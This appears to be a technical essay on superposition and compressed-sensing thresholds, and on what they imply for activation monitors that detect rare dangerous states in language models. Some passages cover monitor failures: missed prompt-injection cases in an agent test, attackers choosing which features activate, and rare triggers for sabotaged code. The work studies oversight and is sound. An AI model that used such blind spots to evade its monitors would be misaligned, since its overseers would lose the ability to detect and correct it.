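# Sparsity phase transitions and the limits of reliably monitoring rare internal features

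## Features, superposition and activation monitors

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Activation monitoring means reading those numbers while the network runs to catch states that its operator would want to know about, such as those that arise when a user seeks help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind has put such monitors into user-facing versions of its language model Gemini, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The states that matter most tend to be rare, and a network may represent a rare property with the same numbers it uses for thousands of others. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements, studies the same kind of sharing and has exact results on when recovery fails.

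### Activations as sums of features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a given layer outputs an activation vector y, a list of d numbers, where d is in the thousands for large models. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own state whose value the network may represent, such as whether the text is in French, whether a piece of code contains a security flaw, or whether the answer being written is false. There are n features, and z_i is the value of feature i, with z_i = 0 when the property is absent. Most features are absent at any given token, and k is the number that are active there.

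The usual working model gives each feature its own direction in the d-dimensional space and treats the activation vector as the sum of the active directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. With the directions a_1, …, a_n as the columns of a matrix A, the dictionary, this reads

y = Az + noise,

where the noise covers whatever the sum leaves out. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out this picture for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

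Some direct evidence supports the additive form. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed a vision network an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball and an image of both together. The activation vectors for the two separate images added up to something close to the vector for the combined image. Ten further examples gave similar results (p < 10⁻⁵), while the raw pixels showed no such effect. The additive model is still an assumption, though, and does not fit every case. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss language models that arrange the days of the week and the months of the year on circles, which a single direction per feature describes poorly.

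A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions. If a model represents n features as directions in that space and n is larger than d, some of the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. By the Welch bound, at least one pair among n unit vectors has an inner product with an absolute value of at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.015.

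The price of overlap appears when someone tries to read one feature back. Taking the inner product of y with the unit direction a_i gives

a_i·y = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (a_i·a_j) z_j + a_i·noise.

The sum in the middle is interference, the part of the readout that comes from other active features. Suppose 100 other features are active, each with value 1, and every overlap has magnitude 0.015, the floor. If the signs of the overlaps are random, most of the contributions cancel and the interference is typically around 0.15, well below the 1 contributed by an active feature of value 1. If all the signs agree, the interference reaches 1.5 and exceeds that contribution. A guarantee that covers every combination of features can therefore be much weaker than one that covers only typical combinations.

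### Three colours in a plane

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colour. It stores three features, the amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1, in two dimensions. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so the directions are 120 degrees apart. Any two have inner product −1/2. Its absolute value equals the Welch floor for n = 3 and d = 2, so no three directions in a plane can have a smaller maximum overlap.

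The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of red, green and blue to a colour does not change its vector. Two colours share a vector only if they differ by such an equal amount. If colours can have at most two active components, each has at least one component at zero. Adding an equal amount to all three components would make all three active, and subtracting one would make the zero component negative. No two permitted colours therefore share a vector, so the vector's two numbers are enough to identify the colour.

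This fails when three components are active. A dark red with (r, g, b) = (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with (1, 2/3, 2/3) both map to (1/3, 0). White, with all three components at full strength, maps to the origin, as does black. Shi and colleagues note that, for the same layout of three directions, no decoder can distinguish the fully active pattern from the empty one.

Even with two active colours, the information may be present but hard to read. A monitor for red that takes the inner product with (1, 0) obtains r − (g + b)/2. Half-strength red alone and full red mixed with full green both score 1/2. Half-strength red mixed with full green scores 0, the same as no colour at all. A decoder that searches for the one or two colours behind the vector gets all of these cases right, so recovery depends on the decoder as well as on k. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the change from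 failure to recovery is abrupt for large, suitably random dictionaries, and sparse optimisation succeeds once d passes a constant multiple of k ln(n/k).

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and alarms

In a trained network nobody hands the monitor a dictionary. Two tools stand in for it.

A linear probe scores an activation vector by its inner product with one fixed direction w. Researchers label examples with and without the property of interest, then fit w so that the positives score high and the negatives low. The probe therefore detects only a property that someone thought to label. For a text of many tokens, the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe averages the score over the tokens. The fitted w need not equal the direction a_i of the target feature. Training can tilt w away from common features that would otherwise interfere, but with n larger than d, w cannot be orthogonal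 to all of them if their directions span the space.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, trained it on unlabelled activations alone. The standard design has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc y + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns y into a much longer list f of latents, and the ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the remaining latents. Training minimises the squared error between y and ŷ plus a penalty on the latents, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector from few of them. The columns of W_dec then serve as an estimated dictionary. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a small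 Qwen3 model, aiming for 80 or 160 active latents per token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The designer chooses the number of latents, so it doesn't show how many features the network has.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) combined the two tools in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* by fitting a linear probe to the 1,024 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples.

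An activation monitor uses such a score to decide what to flag. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. The activation monitor is a far smaller classifier and reuses numbers the main model has already computed, so it can score every token. The monitor in that paper flags a conversation at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the monitor flags at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations. Policy determines what happens after a flag, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists stopping the task, escalating the request and calling in a human as options. Kramár and colleagues also tested a version with two thresholds, in which a language model reviews the cases whose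 scores fall between them.

At a given threshold, a monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its recall is the share of dangerous cases it flags. Raising the threshold cannot increase either rate. Researchers often also report the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random dangerous case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable as an alarm. One of Gao's tests used a software agent that met malicious instructions hidden in its tools' results. A monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on this test, but at a threshold set beforehand for 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe act. Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases in advance, so this result is more a warning than an estimate of recall.

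### Where rarity matters

A network may never store a rare feature, in which case an activation monitor has nothing to read. Leaving a feature out raises the network's loss only on inputs where the feature is active, so a rare feature is less likely to be stored unless errors on it are heavily penalized. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important and gave the other three no direction. It represented more of them when the features were sparse.

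An unsupervised search can miss a feature that the network stores. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest SAE. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text was close to one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever fire). By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents to have that even chance, and their largest had some 12 million. Several broader latents may still represent the concept together, which helps with reconstruction but is less useful to an operator who wants a single latent to monitor.

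Probes don't require a search for the feature, because someone names the property in advance, but they do need examples of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten positive examples, alongside 1,750 negative ones for spam and 340 for dishonest answers. The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Spam is common and familiar to language models, so only the labels were scarce here. Labels can be scarce even for a feature that the network represents well.

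Monitors also produce many false alarms when the base rate, the share of dangerous cases in all traffic, is low. If one case in 100,000 is dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about a thousand false alarms for each true one. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight when they chose their thresholds. The right fix for a failing monitor depends on which of these problems it has, because more labels do not help with a property that the network has discarded, and a wider SAE does not change the base rate.

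A feature's rarity is also different from k, the number of features active together. If a layer has 100,000 features, each active on one token in a thousand, about 100 are active on a typical token. Adding a feature that fires once in a million tokens, independently of the rest, barely changes the average k. When the new feature does fire, about 100 others fire with it and interfere with its readout. The interference on each occasion would be the same if the feature fired a thousand times as often. This is often obscured in toy models, which usually give every feature the same probability of being active, so that making features rarer also makes k smaller. In a real network, the rarest features share a layer with very common ones. The recovery threshold depends on δ = d/n, the dimensions per feature, and ρ = k/d, the active features per dimension. The monitored feature's frequency affects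 these ratios only through its tiny contribution to k.

These thresholds may not predict how well a monitor detects rare dangerous states. They describe when a specified decoder that knows the dictionary can recover all active features at once. A monitor needs to detect only one feature, but it works with an estimated direction and must raise few false alarms, so it might succeed where full recovery is impossible or fail where full recovery is easy. If trained networks pack their features near or beyond the threshold, some missed detections may result from how the network stores information, and training the monitor better would not fix them. If networks stay well within the threshold, missed detections must come from the probes and autoencoders, the data used to build them, or features that the network never stored.

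## When a network stores a rare feature at all

If training leaves a feature out of a layer, its column a_i in the dictionary is zero, and a monitor on that layer can detect the feature only through other features that tend to occur with it. It is hard to tell whether a large network has left out rare features, because nobody has a list of the features it could have stored. Researchers have therefore studied this question mostly in small networks with synthetic features, and most of this work builds on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

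The toy model squeezes n feature values into d dimensions and then rebuilds them:

y = Az, ẑ = ReLU(Aᵀy + b) = ReLU(AᵀAz + b).

The paper writes this as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with W for A and x for z. Entry i of Aᵀy is the readout of feature i, interference included. The ReLU clears negative entries, and a negative bias b also removes small positive interference, at the cost of shrinking the true values. Each z_i is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the average of

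L = Σ_i I_i (z_i − ẑ_i)².

The importance I_i is a weight that the experimenter sets. A language model has no such setting, and the nearest equivalent is how much a feature helps the model predict the next token.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has n = 2 and d = 1, so that A is just a pair of numbers. The losses are easiest to follow for features that are either 0 or 1, a version that Shi and colleagues work through for two equally important and equally frequent features. More generally, let the first feature have importance 1 and be active with probability p₁, and let the second have importance I and be active with probability p₂. If the features are independent and the bias is zero, the three natural arrangements have these losses:

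| A | Outcome for the second feature | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | dropped | I·p₂ |
| [0, 1] | has its own dimension; the first feature is dropped | p₁ |
| [1, −1] | shares the dimension with the first | (1 + I)·p₁·p₂ |

In the shared arrangement, the two features push y in opposite directions. The network decodes y = 1 as the first feature and y = −1 as the second, and the ReLU sets the negative output to zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, because they then cancel and the network outputs zero for both.

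Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss than dropping the second feature when p₁ < I/(1 + I). The first feature must therefore be active less than half the time if the two are equally important, and less than about 9 per cent of the time if the second is a tenth as important. If the second feature is much more important, giving it the whole dimension can produce the lowest loss. With I = 10 and both features active 20 per cent of the time, the loss is 2 for dropping the second feature, 0.44 for sharing and 0.2 for giving the second feature the whole dimension.

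Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training ten networks at each of many settings. They kept the two features equally frequent and varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. All three outcomes appeared, with abrupt changes between them. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind gave an exact solution for the case without a bias and found that some of the changes are gradual. His solution has a fourth outcome, for features that are both frequent and important, in which the network gives the two features nearly the same direction and confuses them.

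The second feature's own frequency p₂ cancels out of the condition for sharing, because dropping the feature and sharing with it both cause errors only when it is active. This tiny network therefore stores a one-in-a-million feature as easily as a common one, but this no longer holds when features are packed more tightly.

### Why rarer features lose their place

A network can store 2d features in d dimensions by arranging them in opposite pairs. With more than 2d directions, at least two must have a positive inner product, so one active feature raises the readout of another that is absent. The ReLU does not remove this positive interference, and a bias large enough to remove it also lowers the readouts of features that are present. Storing an extra feature adds error even when that feature is inactive, because making room for it pushes the other directions closer together. It reduces error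 only when the feature is active, so storing a sufficiently rare feature increases the average error.

Elhage and colleagues showed this with five features in two dimensions, each active 5 per cent of the time. The five feature vectors formed a regular pentagon. As one feature became rarer, the other vectors moved towards its vector. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed abruptly to one in which the rare feature's vector was zero and the other four formed two pairs of opposite vectors.

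Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same model with 10,000 equally important features. When all features were equally frequent and 50 were active on average, narrow networks stored some and dropped the rest, although nothing distinguished the two groups. The share stored rose smoothly to 100% as the width d grew. Dropping a feature adds a loss that depends on its frequency and not on d, while storing it adds a loss from interference, which grows with the number of active features and falls with width. The two losses balance at a width proportional to k ln(n/k), where k is here the average number of active features. In this experiment k ln(n/k) is about 265, but the theory does not determine the constant that multiplies it. When frequencies differ, the rarest features are the last to get a direction, and storing every feature takes a wider network.

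Whether a network stores a feature depends on the feature's importance in much the same way. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a network to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions, with each feature 0.9 times as important as the one before and active 5 per cent of the time. The network stored 22 features and completely dropped the 10 least important, so the cutoff was about a tenth of the top feature's importance.

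Whether a network stores a rare feature also depends on how it is trained and for how long. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that *Toy Models* style networks dropped more features when trained on inputs altered to cause errors than under standard training, at settings where each feature was inactive 78 to 90 per cent of the time. Bal gave 20 features 20 dimensions, enough for each to have its own. When each feature was active 1 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of them still shared dimensions after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so the network learns it slowly, and training may end before the feature is represented as it would be at the optimum.

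### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat a layer's dimensions as a budget. The capacity of feature i is

C_i = (a_i·a_i)² / Σ_j (a_i·a_j)²,

which is 1 for a feature with a dimension of its own, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair of equal length, and 0 for a dropped feature. The capacities add up to at most d. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. Features that would gain less than this even from their first bit of capacity get none, and those that would gain more even from their last get a full dimension.

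To get exact boundaries, the paper uses a different toy network, which computes a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i z_i², with fewer units than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis κ is then the average of z_i⁴, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. The average loss is

(κ − 1) Σ_i (|a_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (a_i·a_j)².

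The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second measures interference. Higher kurtosis gives the first sum more weight, which favours storing more features even if they overlap somewhat. When κ is 3 or less, the d most important features each get their own dimension and the network drops the rest. When κ is above 3, a feature gets its own dimension if v_i exceeds a level λ, which depends on the total budget. The network drops features with v_i below 2λ/(κ − 1), and those in between share dimensions.

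If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniform between −a and a, its kurtosis κ is 9/(5p), so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.01, the kurtosis is 180, and features down to about a ninetieth of λ still get some capacity.

The threshold shows what happens when all features become sparse together, because the model gives every feature the same kurtosis. The model also fixes every variance at 1, so a rarer feature must take larger values when it occurs. The result therefore doesn't show that rarity itself protects a feature, and it doesn't cover a feature that is much rarer than its neighbours but no stronger when active. The number 3 is specific to this quadratic network, although Scherlis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained versions with ReLU and another common activation function.

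### Power-law frequencies and language models

Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow a power law, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) gave the features of the toy model frequencies proportional to 1/i^α, where i is the feature's rank. They then varied weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights at each step. Under strong weight decay, the networks stored roughly the d most frequent features and dropped the tail. On the same data, reversing weight decay so that it pushed every direction towards length 1 led the networks to store nearly all the features.

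Width affects the loss differently in the two regimes. If the network stores only the d most frequent features, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped ones, which for α above 1 falls as 1/d^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13 per cent of the loss. If the network stores every feature, the loss comes from interference and falls roughly as 1/d, so doubling the width roughly halves it. Even in the second regime, the most frequent features, about d²/2 of them, had long directions with small overlaps, while the rest had shorter directions and larger overlaps. A monitor for a rare feature would therefore have a weaker signal and more interference.

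Liu and colleagues also examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature, looked at the output layer, which has one direction per token, and concluded that the models store nearly every feature. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width, and the part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/d^0.91, close to the toy prediction. This is the best evidence here from real models, but it concerns features that the tokenizer lists in advance, so it cannot show whether an inner layer has dropped a rare abstract property, such as an intention to deceive. The loss function may also matter, since Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss used to train language models favours giving even unimportant tokens a nonzero direction.

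Some evidence that networks drop features comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which small models below a critical width reached a floor where their loss stopped improving, which was attributed to discarded features. The critical width had the same k ln(n/k) form. The phase diagram, the 2.5-fold cut-off and the kurtosis threshold come only from toy models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the geometry and the course of training would.

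### Storing a feature and recovering it

The sharp transition in compressed sensing, the recovery threshold, concerns whether a decoder can recover all the active features once the dictionary A is fixed, regardless of their importance. In the toy model, by contrast, training produces A, the decoder is always a single ReLU layer, and what happens to each feature depends on its own importance and frequency. Elhage and colleagues noticed the resemblance between the two transitions but left open whether they are connected.

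The critical width in Guo and colleagues' work has the same form, k ln(n/k), as the compressed-sensing bound. They interpret this as the width below which a single thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed dictionary and training no longer benefits from storing every feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove conditions under which the same ReLU readout identifies the active features of a suitable fixed dictionary.

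Storage and recovery have separate thresholds, so a decoder might perfectly recover every feature a layer stores even though the layer does not store the dangerous one. Suppose training could have stored 100,000 features but kept only 50,000. The recovery threshold then depends only on those 50,000 and on how many of them are active together, so dropping the rest makes recovery easier.

When two equally frequent on/off features share a dimension as an opposite pair, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are. The ReLU readout explains nearly all of that variance when the features are rare. Shi and colleagues therefore caution that a low linear-probe score does not show that a feature is absent.

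### Rare states with high stakes

In the toy loss, dropping a state that occurs once in a million tokens raises the loss as much as dropping one that occurs once in a thousand only if the rarer state has a thousand times the importance. That importance, I_i, measures only the state's effect on the training loss, not how dangerous the state is. If an attacker and a defender ask for the same piece of code, and the training text continues in the same way for both, the network can drop the difference between them without raising its loss, however much that difference matters to the operator.

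A network is less likely to leave out a rare feature that changes what the model does. If a rare trigger makes a model write sabotaged code, some of its activation vectors between the trigger and the output must differ from those on ordinary inputs. Training that penalises the sabotage also makes it important to distinguish the trigger from ordinary inputs. But the difference in activations may be a combination of more common features, with no direction of its own.

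Dangerous states also tend to occur alongside harmless ones, and networks can merge features that occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that were always active together. The networks stored each pair's sum and discarded the difference when the pairs were frequent, but kept all the features separate when the pairs were active 5 per cent of the time or less. They did not test a rare feature that accompanies a much more common one, which is the case a monitor for attackers among ordinary programmers would face.

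A large model can store information that is rare in its training data. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people whose names presumably occur less than once in a million tokens. This information may be stored in the weights and affect the activations only when a prompt calls for it, so it does not guarantee a readable feature at a chosen layer. An operator can test for such a feature by creating examples of the dangerous state and fitting a probe to them. If the probe can tell new examples from harmless ones that differ only in that state, the layer contains information about the state. If it fails, the layer may have lost the feature, or the probe may be the wrong decoder for it.

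## The sharp threshold for recovering every active feature

Even if a layer stores every feature of interest and we know the dictionary A exactly, we still have to work out from an activation vector y which features are active and how strongly. The same problem arises in compressed sensing, usually for a camera or medical scanner, where z is the image and each of the d numbers in y is one measurement of it.

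### Why a sparse solution can be unique

The equation y = Az puts d conditions on n unknowns. When n is larger than d, any solution is one of infinitely many, because adding a vector that A maps to zero gives another solution. Sparsity can make the solution unique. If two different solutions each had at most k nonzero entries, their difference would have at most 2k, and A would map it to zero. This can happen only if some set of 2k columns of A is linearly dependent. When the entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution, every set of up to d columns is linearly independent. Donoho and Tanner (2005) therefore note in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* that 2k + 1 measurements determine the sparse solution. At d = 4,096, that allows about 2,000 active features.

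Finding the solution is much harder. The direct method tries every set of k columns until one reproduces y, and for n = 10⁶ and k = 100 there are about 10⁴⁴² sets. ℓ1 minimisation replaces this search with a problem that standard software can solve:

minimise Σ_i |z_i| subject to Az = y.

If features cannot be negative, the condition z ≥ 0 joins the constraints.

The three colour directions in the plane show how this works and how it fails. Any two solutions there differ by the same amount t in all three components. For half-strength red, the candidates are (1/2 + t, t, t), and the sum of absolute values is smallest at t = 0, which is the right answer. For full red with full green, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and the sum is smallest at t = −1, which gives (0, 0, −1), or minus one unit of blue. Requiring z ≥ 0 rules this out, and the method then recovers every colour with one or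 two active components.

Without noise, whether ℓ1 minimisation succeeds depends only on which features are active and on the signs of their values, so it recovers a weak feature as easily as a strong one.

### Restricted isometry and the k ln(n/k) bound

A common way to prove that ℓ1 minimisation works uses the restricted isometry property, which Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced. A matrix has this property for s active features, with constant ε, if

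(1 − ε)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries, where ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of z. Any s columns then behave almost like orthogonal directions, even though all n columns together cannot. If ε is small enough for s = 2k, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every vector with at most k active features.

A counting argument shows how many dimensions a random matrix needs. For one fixed set of s columns, the chance that A distorts some length by more than ε falls exponentially with d. This decrease outweighs the number of such sets, roughly (en/s)^s, once d exceeds a constant multiple of s ln(n/s), so A is then likely to keep the distortion within ε for all of them at once. This gives the bound d = O(k log(n/k)). The dimensions needed grow in proportion to the number of active features but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

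The argument does not give a useful constant. *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Maleki and Montanari, 2010) notes that even the best restricted-isometry estimates for Gaussian matrices covered a fairly small part of the region in which ℓ1 minimisation succeeds. A dictionary can therefore fail this test and still allow recovery.

### Decoding in steps

General-purpose solvers are slow when there are a million unknowns. Iterative soft thresholding is a simpler method that starts from z = 0 and repeats two operations:

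r = y − Az, z ← η(z + Aᵀr; θ).

The residual r is the part of y that the current estimate does not explain. The soft-thresholding function η moves each entry towards zero by θ and sets entries with magnitude below θ to zero.

In the first step, Aᵀr is Aᵀy, the list of all n linear readouts with their interference. Thresholding removes most of the readouts that contain only interference. In the second step, the interference comes only from errors in the first estimate, so it is weaker if that estimate was reasonably accurate, and thresholding again can remove more of it. The ReLU readout of the toy model is a single step of this kind, with a version of η that allows no negative values. A standard sparse autoencoder's encoder has the same form, with learned weights in place of Aᵀ.

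With a suitable step size and a fixed threshold, the iteration converges to a minimum of

½‖y − Az‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|.

This is the lasso, which allows for noise by not requiring Az to equal y exactly. It approaches ℓ1 minimisation as λ goes to zero. FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, solves the same problem but takes each step from a point slightly beyond the current estimate, in the direction of the last change. After t steps, the guaranteed bound on the gap between its objective value and the minimum shrinks as 1/t², compared with 1/t for the plain method. FISTA is faster, but once it has converged it recovers the same vectors as any other lasso solver.

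Approximate message passing (AMP), which Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, introduced, adds one term to the residual:

r_t = y − Az_t + (m_t/d) r_{t−1},

where m_t is the number of nonzero entries in the current estimate z_t. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, explain why the term matters. Every step uses the same A, so the errors in the estimate come to depend on A, and the interference stops behaving like fresh random noise. In large systems the extra term cancels this dependence. They proved that, for Gaussian matrices, each entry of z_t + Aᵀr_t then behaves like the true feature value plus normal noise. The variance of that noise follows a recursion called state evolution:

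τ²_{t+1} = σ² + (1/δ) · E[(η(Z + τ_t G) − Z)²].

Here Z has the distribution of the feature values, G is a standard normal variable and σ² is the variance of the noise in each coordinate of y. The expectation is the average squared error of the new estimate. Dividing it by δ = d/n gives the interference, which grows as more features share each dimension.

The recursion's predictions are accurate at moderate sizes. The second part of *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) tested them on 5,000 features in 1,500 dimensions, with 4.5 per cent of the features active. The predicted curves for the squared error, the share of active features missed and the share of inactive features wrongly switched on were hard to tell apart from the observed ones. In another test with 1,000 features and 1,000 steps, iterative soft thresholding without the extra term broke down at substantially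 smaller values of ρ = k/d than AMP did.

### Faces of a projected polytope

Before AMP existed, Donoho and Tanner used geometry to find the threshold for ℓ1 minimisation. The vectors with Σ|z_i| ≤ 1 form a polytope, which for n = 3 is an octahedron. When scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1, a vector with one active feature sits at a corner, one with two lies on an edge, and one with three lies on a triangular face. Multiplying by A projects the polytope from n dimensions down to d. ℓ1 minimisation recovers z if the face containing z stays on the outside of the projected shape. If the face ends up in the interior, some other vector with a smaller sum of absolute values produces the same y.

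With the three colour directions, the octahedron projects to a hexagon. All six corners survive, so ℓ1 minimisation recovers every vector with a single active feature, positive or negative. Only six of the twelve edges survive, those that join features of opposite sign, so the method recovers exactly half of the signed patterns with two active features. The edge between positive red and positive green falls inside the hexagon, which is why the method failed on that mixture. For nonnegative features, the relevant polytope is the triangle that joins the three positive corners, and its corners and edges all survive.

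Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, state the general rule: the fraction of sign patterns that ℓ1 minimisation recovers equals the fraction of faces that survive. For a large random A, this fraction stays close to 1 as ρ rises and then drops to nearly 0 at a critical value that depends only on δ. They call this value the weak threshold. Below it, ℓ1 minimisation recovers almost all sparse vectors, though there may be exceptions. Below a lower, strong threshold there are, with probability close to 1, no exceptions. When a layer has half as many dimensions as features, the thresholds are:

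| At δ = 1/2 | Weak threshold for ρ | Strong threshold for ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Signed features | 0.385 | 0.089 |
| Nonnegative features | 0.558 | 0.134 |

For 8,192 signed features in 4,096 dimensions, almost every combination of up to about 1,580 active features is recoverable, but recovery of every combination is guaranteed only up to about 370. If the features are known to be nonnegative, these limits rise to about 2,290 and 550.

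The strong threshold matters when the active features are not selected at random. Donoho and Tanner (2005) apply it to error correction against an opponent who knows A and places the errors where they do the most harm. An attacker who could choose which features a prompt activates would pose a similar problem for a monitor. Ordinary text might also pose this problem if features that tend to occur together have similar directions.

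In *Living on the Edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) give a more general reason for the sharp change. The changes to z that do not increase Σ|z_i| form a cone. ℓ1 minimisation fails if this cone contains a nonzero change that A maps to zero. The vectors that A maps to zero form a subspace of n − d dimensions, which has a random orientation when A is Gaussian. Such a subspace almost never meets another subspace of d or fewer dimensions except at the origin, and it always meets a larger one. They prove that a cone behaves in nearly the same way, with a number called its statistical dimension replacing the ordinary dimension. Recovery therefore becomes likely once d exceeds the cone's statistical dimension, and the change from failure to success happens as d increases by about √n.

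That range is narrow when d is a sizeable fraction of n. It is less informative when n = 10⁶ and d = 4,096, because the theorem requires a margin of almost 7√n, or 7,000 dimensions, for 99 per cent confidence, which is more than the layer has. A limit theorem by Donoho and Tanner provides better support for such crowded layers. It covers cases where n grows much faster than d, as long as ln n stays small compared with d.

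### A formula for the weak threshold

State evolution gives the same threshold in a few lines. Suppose there is no external noise and AMP is close to the right answer, so that the remaining noise in its readouts has a standard deviation τ far smaller than any active value. Set the threshold at xτ. An active feature passes it, and the estimate is off by the noise plus the shrinkage, with an average squared error of (1 + x²)τ². An inactive feature adds an error only when noise carries it past the threshold. On one side, this contributes h(x)τ² on average, where

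h(x) = (1 + x²)Φ(−x) − xφ(x),

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(−x) is its probability below −x. A signed feature can stray past the threshold on either side, so its contribution is κh(x)τ² with κ = 2. For nonnegative features κ = 1.

A share ρδ of the n features is active. Errors shrink from one step to the next if

(1/δ) · [ρδ(1 + x²) + (1 − ρδ)κh(x)] < 1.

Solving for ρ and choosing the best x gives the formula that Donoho, Maleki and Montanari published in 2009:

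ρ(δ) = max over x ≥ 0 of [1 − (κ/δ)h(x)] / [1 + x² − κh(x)].

They found that it matched the curves from polytope geometry to within numerical precision. Amelunxen and colleagues later supplied the last step in proving that the two agree.

When n is much larger than d, keeping the errors from inactive features small requires x² to be about 2 ln(n/d), and the maximum is then close to 1/x². This gives the approximation

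k ≈ d/(2 ln(n/d)),

which holds for signed and nonnegative features alike, although the exact thresholds still differ at realistic sizes. For a layer with d = 4,096, rounded to the nearest ten, the largest recoverable k is:

| Number of features n | Approximation | Formula, signed | Formula, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 640 | 600 | 730 |
| 1,000,000 | 370 | 370 | 420 |
| 10,000,000 | 260 | 270 | 290 |

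Storing 100 times as many features thus slightly more than halves the number of active features that can all be recovered. The layer described earlier has 100,000 features with about 100 active at a time, far below the limit of 600. At n = 10⁶, the threshold corresponds to d ≈ 1.4 k ln(n/k), which gives the constant that the restricted-isometry bound leaves unspecified.

These are weak thresholds. For small δ, the strong threshold for signed features is approximately d/(2e ln(n/(d√π))). With n = 10⁶, this gives about 150 active features, which somewhat overstates the true value. Guaranteeing recovery of every combination therefore reduces the capacity by more than half.

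The formula applies to ℓ1 minimisation and to AMP with soft thresholding, and other decoders have different thresholds. *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari, 2013) shows that AMP can use any suitable denoiser, a rule for estimating values from noisy readouts. Recovery succeeds when δ exceeds the denoiser's worst-case average squared error on readouts with noise of variance 1. A denoiser that uses extra structure, such as features that switch on in known groups, can therefore reduce the number of dimensions needed. Without such structure, changing the denoiser helps little in a crowded layer, because the proportional improvement over soft thresholding from any other rule that treats each feature separately shrinks to zero as δ does.

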